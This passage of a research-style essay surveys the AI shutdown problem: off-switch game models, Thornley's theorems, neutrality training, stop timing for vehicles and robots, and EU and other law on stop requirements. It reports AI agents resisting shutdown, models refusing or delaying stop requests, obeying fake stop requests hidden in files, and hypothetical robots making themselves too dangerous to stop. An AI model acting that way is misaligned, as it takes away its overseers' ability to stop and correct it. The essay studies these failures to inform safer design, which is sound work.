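- It can propose the action and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off.

A rational person who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0, the same holds for the averages:

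E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the robot gives U a 0.6 probability of being +10 and a 0.4 probability of being −20. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person will allow the action if it is good and block it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains by deferring because the person knows whether the action is good, while the robot has only probabilities.

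In the model that Soares and colleagues used, the probability of a press doesn't depend on whether the robot's action is good, so the robot learns nothing from one. In the off-switch game, however, a press is evidence that the robot was about to do something bad.

### Mistaken people and overconfident robots

The result weakens if the person makes mistakes. Let e be the probability that the person makes the wrong choice, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, waiting is then worth 6 − 14e, so the robot should still defer unless the person is wrong more than 43 per cent of the time.

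A robot that is more confident about U tolerates much less human error. If it is 99 per cent sure that U is +10, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. It therefore does better by ignoring the person if e, the share of the person's choices it expects to be wrong, is more than about 2 per cent. If it is completely sure that U is +10, it does better by ignoring the person whenever there is any chance of a mistaken press.

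Sometimes the robot would be right to ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to give the child an off-switch. But a car that was overconfident in its own driving could also ignore a competent adult who tried to switch it off.

They also derive a formula for a robot whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution:

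Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

- Δ is how much better waiting is than the next best option.
- μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the robot's estimate.
- π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U.
- Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess.

The first term is the benefit of the person's judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. The robot defers to the person only when the benefit exceeds the loss.

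Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no information about what people want can't choose useful actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable to the person when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty. Uncertainty beyond that made the robot more likely to defer but less useful, and the loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

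*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the deeper objection that the agent must already be trying to do what is best for the person, which nobody knows how to ensure. Programmers could also be wrong about how the agent should learn what people want. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might study whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but have no doubt about its flawed goal, and so resist attempts to stop it drugging people.

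*The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that an agent with another way to find out what people want may prefer to disable its switch and learn before deciding. In the game, switching off is also immediate and harmless, which it often isn't for a heavy machine.

### Learning from interruptions

A robot that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid its off-switch without knowing what the switch is. If operators keep stopping it in one place and it earns less reward there, it may learn to go elsewhere. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) call a learning method safely interruptible if such interruptions don't change the behaviour the robot eventually learns.

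Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, show the difference. Both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if the robot takes action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over all the actions a′ available next.
- Sarsa uses r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the robot actually takes next.

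Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and γ sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose a truck earns 10 by taking a short road and 8 by taking a long one. A supervisor stops it on half of its trips along the short road, and a stopped trip earns nothing. Sarsa includes the forced stops in its estimate, so it values the short road at 5. The truck learns to take the long road, where there is no supervisor. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best action available, even if the supervisor prevented the truck from taking it. It values the short road at 10, and the truck keeps using it.

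The truck still needs enough uninterrupted trips to discover that the short road is worth 10, so the proof holds only if people limit how often they interrupt. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) notes that unmodified Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a modified version is. The modified version learns from the action the truck would have chosen without the interruption.

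El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to several machines that learn at once, using self-driving cars as an example. If a passenger in one car keeps taking over and braking, the car behind must react each time. It may learn from those interruptions to drive too slowly or follow at the wrong distance, even though nobody has interrupted it. One solution is for the cars to detect interruptions and exclude those moments from what they learn from.

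Safe interruptibility keeps a robot from learning to avoid interruptions during training. But an agent that can plan ahead and knows what its button does could still work out that a press would interfere with its goal.

### Thornley's theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about why it is hard to build a useful agent that does not interfere with its shutdown button.

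The first concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. If six conditions hold, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press when it prefers the button unpressed, and try to cause one when it prefers the button pressed. Most of the conditions seem mild. For example, the agent must have consistent preferences and think at least one step ahead. The most contentious condition is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

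This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one. For lives of the same length, it prefers more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can be indifferent between the two lives in at most six of these pairs, because adding one fact to either side of a tie breaks it. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 pairs, which gives it a reason to influence when it is shut down.

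The third theorem links an agent's patience to its resistance to shutdown. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, which seems to require only modest patience. Thornley shows that it would also give up the 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. A more patient agent would sacrifice even more, but an impatient agent is less useful.

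Thorstad replies that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it, but drops it when its owner says so. A request is also evidence that carrying on may be harmful, as in the off-switch game. If the agent cares about what people want, it won't be indifferent to tampering with the button after they ask it to stop.

Developers could try to train such an aversion to tampering into an agent. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable, because the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering it was trained against. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent from tampering when it has an unusually good opportunity. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't prove that real agents will resist shutdown. But the maker of a heavy machine needs evidence that its software won't resist, and that evidence is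 hard to get for the reasons Thornley gives.

### Making an agent neutral about when it stops

The second and third theorems assume that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that don't meet this condition. They would have preferences between possible lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths.

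People have incomplete preferences too. Someone might be unable to choose between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still be unable to choose if the mint had chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley defines lacking a preference as choosing at random between the options.

In one of Thornley's examples, an agent cares only about making paperclips. It can let people shut it down, or use the effort that would make one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

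| Choice | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists because its expected score is 1.8 if it resists and 1.2 if it allows shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the choices separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown scores higher whether shutdown comes early (1 against 0) or late (3 against 2), so the agent allows it. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with these preferences never accepts a loss to change the chances of an earlier or later shutdown, a property Thornley calls neutrality.

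The proposal is appealing because it could work even if training gave the agent the wrong goal. Resisting shutdown nearly always takes some time or energy, and a neutral agent won't give up even a little of either to resist. But if resisting had no downside, neutrality wouldn't determine whether the agent resists. Designers would therefore need to make sure that ignoring a stop order always has some downside for the agent.

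Thornley acknowledges other exceptions. The agent might build its paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. Having several separate ways to shut it down would make such an accident much less serious. An agent might also treat surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence that it was powerful, and so expect to make more paperclips if it resisted and survived. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power.

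Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality makes agents less useful. An agent that can collect far more coins by running for longer should usually do so. But a neutral agent is trained to choose at random between a short and a long run, so it will choose the short one half the time, however many coins it misses.

Thornley argues that neutral agents can still make long-term investments. Suppose an agent can earn its user either $1 now or $3 later, with a small chance of shutdown in between. The agent adds up what each option earns under early and late shutdown, without weighting the results by probability. Investing earns $0 if shutdown comes early and $3 if it comes late, for a total of 3. Taking the dollar earns $1 in both cases, for a total of 2, so the agent invests.

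If a robot treated a flat battery as a kind of shutdown, it would have no reason to spend time recharging just to keep running, so its designers would have to make recharging part of the job.

### What training has achieved so far

Cullen and colleagues trained agents to be neutral by rewarding them less for repeatedly choosing the same length of run. The agent plays the same small game many times and can't remember its earlier choices. It moves around a grid collecting coins, and it can press a button that delays its shutdown. Its reward for collecting a coin is

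λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1, which they set at 0.9.
- a is the number of times the agent has already chosen a run of this length.
- i is the number of the current run, and k is how many lengths are available.
- c is the value of the coin, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of this length.

Suppose a run can be either long or short, and the agent chose long for its first two runs. In the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 if it chooses long again and about 1.11 if it chooses short. The agent can't alternate because it can't remember its earlier choices. It does best by choosing each length with 50% probability and then collecting as many coins as it can.

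In the grid games, the training mostly worked. *Towards shutdownable agents*, an updated account from October 2026, reports scores for neutrality and usefulness. A neutrality score of 1 means an agent chose equally between two run lengths, and usefulness is the share of available coins it collected in a run of the chosen length. On unfamiliar grids, ordinary agents scored 0 for neutrality and 0.64 to 0.67 for usefulness. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.75 to 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from relying too much on the grids they had trained on.

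The results for language models were weaker than they first appeared. In April, Cullen and colleagues reported almost perfect neutrality from one model, but they later found that the order of the options had partly caused this result. They repeated the experiment with four models, shuffled the options and let the models reason before answering. The models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality and at least 0.99 for usefulness.

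In a harder test, each model had a written task and could take an action that made a later shutdown more likely but lowered the quality of its work no matter when shutdown came. In one example, the action still raised the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 out of 10. A neutral agent would always decline. The table shows how often the models took the action.

| Model | Ordinary training | Neutrality training | Ordinary training, small gain | Neutrality training, small gain |
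|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training changed the behaviour of all four models in the intended direction, even though it did not include this kind of choice. But the models still gave something up to influence shutdown in 66 to 93 per cent of answers on the main test, where the target under the theory is zero. These were choices in written scenarios, so the figures are not failure rates for real stops. Cullen and colleagues plan to test more complex agents and environments.

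### Ranking shutdown above the task

Another approach is to rank the agent's objectives so that it can't give up its off-switch to do better at its task. Common training methods combine all objectives into a single learned score, which doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey when obedience conflicts with its other goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes keeping five objectives separate, in descending order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. Their weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one.

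Nayebi proves that the agent is corrigible in one round of a version of the off-switch game. Over longer periods, the chance of a violation stays within a limit if the agent has learned each objective accurately enough and plans well enough.

The main objection is that this accuracy is hard to achieve. A large weight also magnifies mistakes. If deference has a weight of 1,000 and the task can earn at most 1, an error of 0.002 in the agent's measure of deference counts twice as much as the whole task. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent could give strong priority to the wrong thing.

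Benavoli and colleagues argue for lexical priority, in which no amount of a lower-ranked good can compensate for any loss of a higher-ranked one. Designers then don't have to choose weights, but following the rule literally can make an agent useless. A truck that gave absolute priority to obeying stop orders would never leave the garage if staying there made a missed order even one-billionth less likely. Designers would have to decide how small a risk the truck may ignore, which brings back the trade-off the ranking was meant to remove.

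Goldstein and Robinson (2025) propose shutdown-seeking agents, whose goal is to be shut down. People get work out of such an agent by letting it shut down only after it has done the work. The main objection is that the agent will shut down immediately if it can, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes of an earlier design. It may then be fairly safe but do nothing useful. If people keep the switch out of its reach until it has finished, it has a reason to make them use the switch sooner, which a heavy robot could do by threatening someone.

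## Shutdown theory when stopping is slow or harmful

Most shutdown theory is about whether an agent will let people switch it off. With a moving truck or a walking robot, people also need to know whether the stop will come in time and whom it might hurt. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay from a discussion at the UK's foreign ministry, treats these problems separately from an agent's motives. People may be unable to switch off a system because it acts faster than they can react, or unwilling to because too much depends on it. Both problems can occur with a truck whose software has no aims of its own.

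### What the basic models leave out

The basic models of shutdown assume, for simplicity, that the stop takes effect at once, that being off is harmless, that a competent person is watching, and that nothing remains to be done afterwards.

In the off-switch game, nothing is moving when the person presses the switch, and waiting does no harm. A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 m in every second before it starts to brake. Soares and colleagues model shutdown as a single final action. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a measure of how likely the agent is to reach its off state within k steps, and sets k to 1, the strictest setting. Suppose a truck's software takes ten steps a second and the truck needs five seconds to stop. If "off" means that the software has stopped, the truck can pass this test while still rolling. If "off" means that the truck is at rest, it can't get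 there in one step, so the measure is zero whether or not the agent makes the stop take longer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assign a value of zero to a robot being off. Zero is an arbitrary choice of scale, but they use the same value whether the robot switches itself off before acting or a person switches it off later. For a self-driving car, this would treat stopping in a motorway lane as no more dangerous than never leaving the garage.

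They do allow for a person who makes mistakes, but that person always answers. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps. It includes the original game as a special case, where the person always checks when the robot asks and can only permit the action or shut the robot down.

The off-switch game also ends when the switch is pressed. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent that has started constructing a building should take down what it has built, which could require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions. It makes whoever controls the agent's surroundings responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary.

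These simplifications are deliberate, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present their game as an abstract model. The simplifications matter when somebody applies the results to a real machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the usual argument for an off-switch assumes people can spot the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard.

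### The off-switch game with a slow, costly stop

The off-switch game can be changed to include late and harmful stops. This version is an illustration and does not come from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. As in the earlier example, the robot's action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −20 with a probability of 0.4, but the person now finds out which only after the robot has started. A timely stop is worth −c, for example because hard braking injures a passenger. With probability q, the stop comes too late and the full loss of 20 follows.

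Starting with a working switch is then worth

6 − 0.4·[(1 − q)·c + 20q]

| Chance that the stop is too late (q) | c = 0 | c = 3 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Starting with the switch disabled is worth −2, and never starting is worth 0. As long as c is below 20, a working switch is at least as good as a disabled one, so the robot has no reason to disable it. But starting with a working switch is still worse than never starting once q exceeds (15 − c)/(20 − c), or about 0.71 when c is 3. If a timely stop loses 15 or more, starting isn't worthwhile even if the switch always works in time.

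When a stop can come too late, the decision to start therefore matters more than the decision to press the switch. If the person can judge the action beforehand, perhaps by checking a truck's route, asking first is still worth 6. Going slower can also help. Suppose q is 0.9 at full speed, which makes starting worth −1.3. If a lower speed cuts q to 0.3 and the gain from 10 to 7, starting is worth about +1.

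*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that people tend to avoid emergency stops because the interruption is costly and restarting takes time. It proposes a separate button that briefly interrupts the automation, which then resumes. This would lower c, and if people pressed the button sooner as a result, it would also lower q.

If c is above 20, a person who knows this won't press the switch even when the robot is doing harm. A robot could therefore avoid being shut down, without touching the switch, by making itself too dangerous to stop, for example by holding a heavy load over somebody.

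### When the agent foresees harm from stopping

If a machine is ordered to stop but predicts that stopping immediately would hurt someone, one view is that it should delay or refuse, because the person giving the order may have less information than the machine about its location and surroundings. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give the example that a system running an electricity network could be dangerous to switch off directly. They say such a system would ideally stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly.

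The opposing view is that the agent's prediction may be the fault that the stop is meant to correct. If a machine obeys a stop command only when it predicts that stopping will turn out well, the off-switch gives no protection against a wrong prediction. The Cruise car that dragged a woman along the road pulled over because its software had misjudged the crash.

Whether a machine should obey every stop order immediately depends partly on who relies on it. A prototype on an empty test track can, because a needless stop there harms nobody. The choice is harder for a car on a public road.

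A remote operator might order a driverless car to halt while it is on a level crossing. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 km/h and its rear will clear the crossing in 10 m. If it brakes immediately at 7 m/s², it stops after 1.2 seconds and 5 m, still on the crossing. If it clears the crossing before braking, it stops 1.2 seconds later.

If the operator is worried about a faulty camera and hasn't noticed the crossing, the car should drive clear of it. But if a child has run into the road just beyond the crossing, driving those extra 10 m could kill the child. The car may also be wrong about its position and not be on a crossing at all.

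An agent that ignores why people press the stop button will delay stopping too often. Suppose a car is ordered to stop on a rail crossing. There is a 1 in 20 chance that a train arrives before anybody can move the car, and being hit by a train is five times as harmful as hitting a pedestrian. Counting a pedestrian collision as 1, stopping at once has an expected loss of 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. If somebody is just beyond the crossing only once in 1,000 times, a car that considered only that rate would drive on. But operators don't order stops at random. If one stop order in three is about a person ahead, and the car would hit that person, driving on has an expected loss of 0.33, so the car should stop.

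When a train is already in sight, the expected loss from stopping rises to nearly 5, and the car should drive clear. If no train is near, it could stop and ask the operator for permission to move off the tracks, as long as it can still move after stopping and the operator answers quickly.

Neither "always obey at once" nor "obey unless you foresee harm" works in all these cases. It is better for designers to decide in advance when a stop may be delayed, and for a controller separate from the AI to apply those rules. For example, the controller might let a vehicle drive off a mapped crossing before stopping, but only if this takes less than two seconds and the controller's own sensors detect nothing ahead. The Singapore Consensus similarly recommends building shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning. A faulty position signal could still cause the controller to make the wrong choice,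 but the AI could not prevent a stop by finding reasons against it.

### Telling a safe delay from resistance

For those 1.2 seconds, a car that is clearing the tracks looks the same as one that is ignoring the order. Asking the agent for its reasons may not show which it is doing.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded software tasks and tested how seven language models responded. The models could stop, defer, refuse, or check whether the request came from a trusted operator. They failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of responses, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for any single model on a single set was 11.7 per cent.

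The table shows the main reasons that models gave for not complying, as a share of non-compliant responses.

| Stated reason | Bug fixes | Command-line tasks | Recorded developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The task is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agrees to stop, but chooses to defer | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
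| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

None of these reasons is that stopping would hurt someone. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues counted every deferral as non-compliance, which is reasonable when a pause in programming harms nobody, but the same rule would count a car as non-compliant if it drove clear of a level crossing before stopping.

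They also caution that a model's stated reason does not establish why it behaved as it did. A truck's AI might say it was looking for a safer place to stop when it was really trying to finish its delivery. But an open deferral at least lets the operator know the order has arrived. In an earlier version of the test, where the models could not verify requests, the model carried on without deferring or refusing in 77 per cent of non-compliant responses.

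Rewarding instant obedience could also make systems more likely to obey fake shutdown requests. When Biyani and colleagues hid such requests in files that AI models read during a task, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32. The models that complied most with genuine requests tended to be the easiest to stop with fake ones.

An observer can judge a delay more easily if the designers have published where the machine may delay, for how long, and how it must behave in the meantime. A car that takes five seconds when the limit is two has broken the rule, whatever the explanation. Testers can also order a stop on the crossing and again on an ordinary stretch of road, where there should be no delay. This would expose an agent that delays everywhere, but not one that has learned to be on a crossing whenever it expects an order to stop.

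### Requiring shutdown only in some circumstances

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad requires an agent to shut down on request, and not try to prevent the request, only in specified circumstances. Otherwise, it should pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the usual rule against causing a shutdown request, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it.

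This allows for the level crossing, since designers could leave it out of C. But Thorstad's C covers only cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and a truck has to stop in many other situations. Thorstad also sets aside honesty, repairing safety measures and preserving people's ability to shut the agent down, all of which matter for a heavy machine.

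A person or system also has to determine whether C applies when the order arrives. If the agent decides, a faulty forecast can again prevent the stop. A list of mapped locations is cruder, but people can check it in advance.

Developers might hope that the agent will learn the exceptions from examples. Thorstad criticises a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that assumes training gives no indication of how an agent will behave in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad replies that real systems generalise, and that one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. This is a good reason to expect an agent trained to obey stop orders to keep obeying them, but it doesn't settle how the agent will obey. A truck that has practised stopping only on flat, empty roads could have learned either "brake at once" or "stop somewhere safe". Both rules fit its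 training equally well but conflict on a level crossing, so the training has to include such places.

Clearer orders would also help. Thorstad cites a test by DeepMind researchers in which three language models stopped resisting shutdown once the instructions explained how to shut down. A car's operator could have separate commands for "stop now" and "clear the crossing, then stop". The default should be whichever is safer when the operator has no time to choose, which may depend on where the car is.

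### Carey and Everitt's conditions for a safe shutdown

Carey and Everitt distinguish an agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, because an agent may try to shut down and fail. They set three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the person requests shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down with certainty.
- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever the information available to them makes carrying on worse, on average, than shutting down.
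- **Caution:** shutting the agent down has an expected value of at least zero for the person, where zero is a neutral outcome.

They prove that an agent that meets all three conditions does no harm on average. If shutting down would be better, the person requests it and the agent obeys; otherwise, carrying on is at least as good. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution means shutting down is worth at least zero.

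Caution rules out the robot that protects itself by holding a load over somebody, because stopping it would do harm. But the condition concerns the average value of stopping, which can be positive even if stopping is sometimes dangerous. Suppose stopping a car is worth +1 on 99 per cent of its route and −50 on the remaining 1 per cent, which is level crossings. The average is +0.49, so the car counts as cautious even though stopping on a crossing could be a disaster. Designers of heavy machines would need to check each kind of situation separately.

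Vigilance requires constant supervision, which a remote assistant who looks at a car only when it asks for help doesn't provide. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that such supervision may be impractical, so they also consider "shutdown-aligned" agents, which shut down whenever they should, with or without an order. Such an agent could handle the level crossing well. But it can manipulate and disobey people while shutting down at the right times, so people lose control of it if they change their minds.

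*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that an agent can accept correction and still do more harm than good on average. A truck that obeys all its orders but always receives them too late could be an example.

### Surroundings that can absorb a stop

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the agent's task. This simplifies the mathematics, but it doesn't fit a car that can stop safely on a quiet street but not on a railway.

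They rely on people and systems outside the agent to handle the consequences of stopping. When somebody switches off an aeroplane's autopilot, a qualified pilot can take over, and if there is no pilot, the system should go to a fail-safe state. In their view, the agent can then give shutdown absolute priority, and people "only need to ensure" that the surrounding infrastructure can handle it.

That can be difficult. A level crossing would need a sensor that detects a stopped car and warns approaching trains. A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs about 28 seconds and 390 m to stop, so the warning has to reach it at least that far from the crossing. A robotaxi company would need enough people to answer calls and tow cars, which San Francisco did not have during its power cut. Other industries plan for stops that take several steps. Perez contrasts the single button on an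 escalator with the sequenced shutdown of a process plant.

In the reworked game, such preparations lower c, the cost of a timely stop, but do not reduce q, the chance that the stop comes too late. *Can't we just unplug it?* recommends either avoiding dependence on unproven systems or planning how to relieve the harm of shutting them down. It also warns that people who rely on a system have a reason to oppose switching it off. If a town's only ambulances were driverless, its officials might hesitate to stop them even after a serious fault.

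### Is staying stoppable a form of corrigibility?

If a truck descends a hill too fast to stop before the next bend, its off-switch is almost as useless as one with a cut wire. Corrigibility requires an agent to preserve people's ability to shut it down, and for a heavy machine that should include staying in states from which it can stop in time.

An agent that accepts being switched off may still fail to prepare for a safe stop. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for construction machinery. They show that an agent made indifferent to its shutdown button would not give up anything, however small, to make the machinery halt safely on command. Penalising an unsafe halt wouldn't help, because the adjustment that makes the agent indifferent also offsets the penalty. By the same reasoning, a self-driving truck indifferent to its shutdown button would take a hill too fast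 to stop safely if doing so saved five seconds.

Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its off-switch above all else might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. Stoppability is a more practical rule. Designers choose a minimum chance of a safe stop, such as 95 per cent, and the agent may do any work that keeps the chance above that level. They can test whether it meets the threshold without knowing what it is trying to achieve, but they still have to measure the chance accurately.

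But stoppability is only one part of corrigibility. A slow robot on a wide base could be stoppable at every moment and still not stop when someone presses its button. A 95 per cent threshold is also much weaker than Carey and Everitt's obedience condition, which requires every shutdown to succeed.

A car on a level crossing with a train coming is not in a stoppable state if its only stopping routine is to brake at once. It can be in one if the routine clears the crossing first and there is room on the other side. The car should therefore enter only when it can see enough clear road beyond the tracks. This rule reduces the danger without removing it, because somebody could still step into that space after the car had entered. At 30 km/h, a car 5 m long takes 1.8 seconds to clear a crossing 10 m wide. On an hour's drive with ten such crossings, it would be on the tracks for 18 seconds, or 0.5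 per cent of the time.

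## What the law requires, and who may order a stop

The law on stopping a machine depends on the kind of machine. In the European Union, machinery law covers a driverless quarry truck, vehicle-approval rules cover a robotaxi, and the AI Act covers certain AI systems whether or not they move anything. Most of these laws deal with whether a stop must exist, but contain much less about who may order it and on what evidence, or who may restart the machine.

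### Must the machine have a stop?

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the best-known legal requirement for an off-switch, does not apply directly to most heavy machines. It covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The procedure must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Reaching a safe state is the hardest part of stopping a humanoid that needs power to stand. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points out that the Act does not define a safe state or explain how a system should reach one.

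In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when Article 14 applies and what it covers. The original start date was 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new ones:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration;
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under the safety laws listed in Section A of the Act's first annex.

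The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this exempts machinery from the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI. Cars were in Section B from the start. Article 14 therefore does not directly require a stop button on a factory humanoid, a driverless truck or a robotaxi.

The law firm Freshfields reports that the exemption for machinery was one of the most disputed points in the negotiations. Supporters argued that a second set of rules on top of machinery law would duplicate requirements and slow innovation. The requirement may still return through machinery law. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that the Commission must add the relevant AI Act requirements to that law in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028.

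The EU's Machinery Regulation introduces a "supervisory function" for autonomous mobile machines. HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, says this lets a supervisor remotely receive information from the machine and stop it safely. This function comes closer than Article 14 to the remote stop that a quarry needs.

The European Union's regulation also covers what happens after a stop. Machines must have clearly marked isolators for every energy source, with locks where reconnecting it could endanger somebody. Stored energy must be able to drain away without risk. Some circuits may stay live, for example to hold parts in place, if the manufacturer takes special steps to protect operators. The instructions must explain what to do after an accident or breakdown, how to free a blocked machine safely, and how to rescue people quickly and gently.

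Rules for driverless cars focus on automatic stops. The EU's approval rules require a minimal risk manoeuvre, which passengers must also be able to request. The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 requires a car to bring itself to a safer condition, but countries have until the end of January 2027 to object to the regulation. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if the car can drive itself safely and legally. China has drafted mandatory standards for automated driving that would require cars to perform risk manoeuvres on their own, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China drafts mandatory safety standards for autonomous driving systems*. China plans to apply the standards from 1 July 2027.

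Neither of two recent proposals would clearly require an off-switch for robots, though both sound as if they would. On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots and gave the public one week to comment. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ethics standard would require a one-touch control that turns off the robot's emotional mode. The robot's motors could keep running. Another standard covers mechanical safety, where an emergency stop would fit better.

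In the United States, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would cover developers above a threshold of computing power and revenue. According to Perez, these developers would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill could therefore affect a robot that depends on a large developer's model, but by restricting the model rather than applying the robot's brakes. The robot would then stand idle if a separate controller was keeping it balanced; otherwise it would fall.

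| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Would it require a stop on a heavy machine? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not directly; machinery and cars are outside it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Adopted | Yes, including remote stopping of autonomous mobile machines |
| EU approval rules for automated cars | In force | Yes, an automatic stop that passengers can also request |
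| UN regulation on automated driving | Open to objections | Yes, an automatic stop |
| China's automated-driving standards | Draft | Yes, an automatic stop |
| China's humanoid ethics standard | Draft | No, it would switch off only the emotional mode |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Only indirectly, through the AI model |

Perez surveyed forty instruments written to govern AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. In three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, the stop applies to an AI system in operation. The other four mostly concern suspending a service or ending a customer's right to use it. The survey leaves out vehicle codes and other laws for activities that existed before AI, so it understates how much law applies to a truck or a robotaxi.

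### Who may order the stop?

A duty to build a stop button does not settle who may press it. Under the AI Act, Perez finds, the power to halt a high-risk system is spread among four parties:

- the person assigned to oversee it can interrupt it;
- the organisation using it must suspend that use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk;
- the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules;
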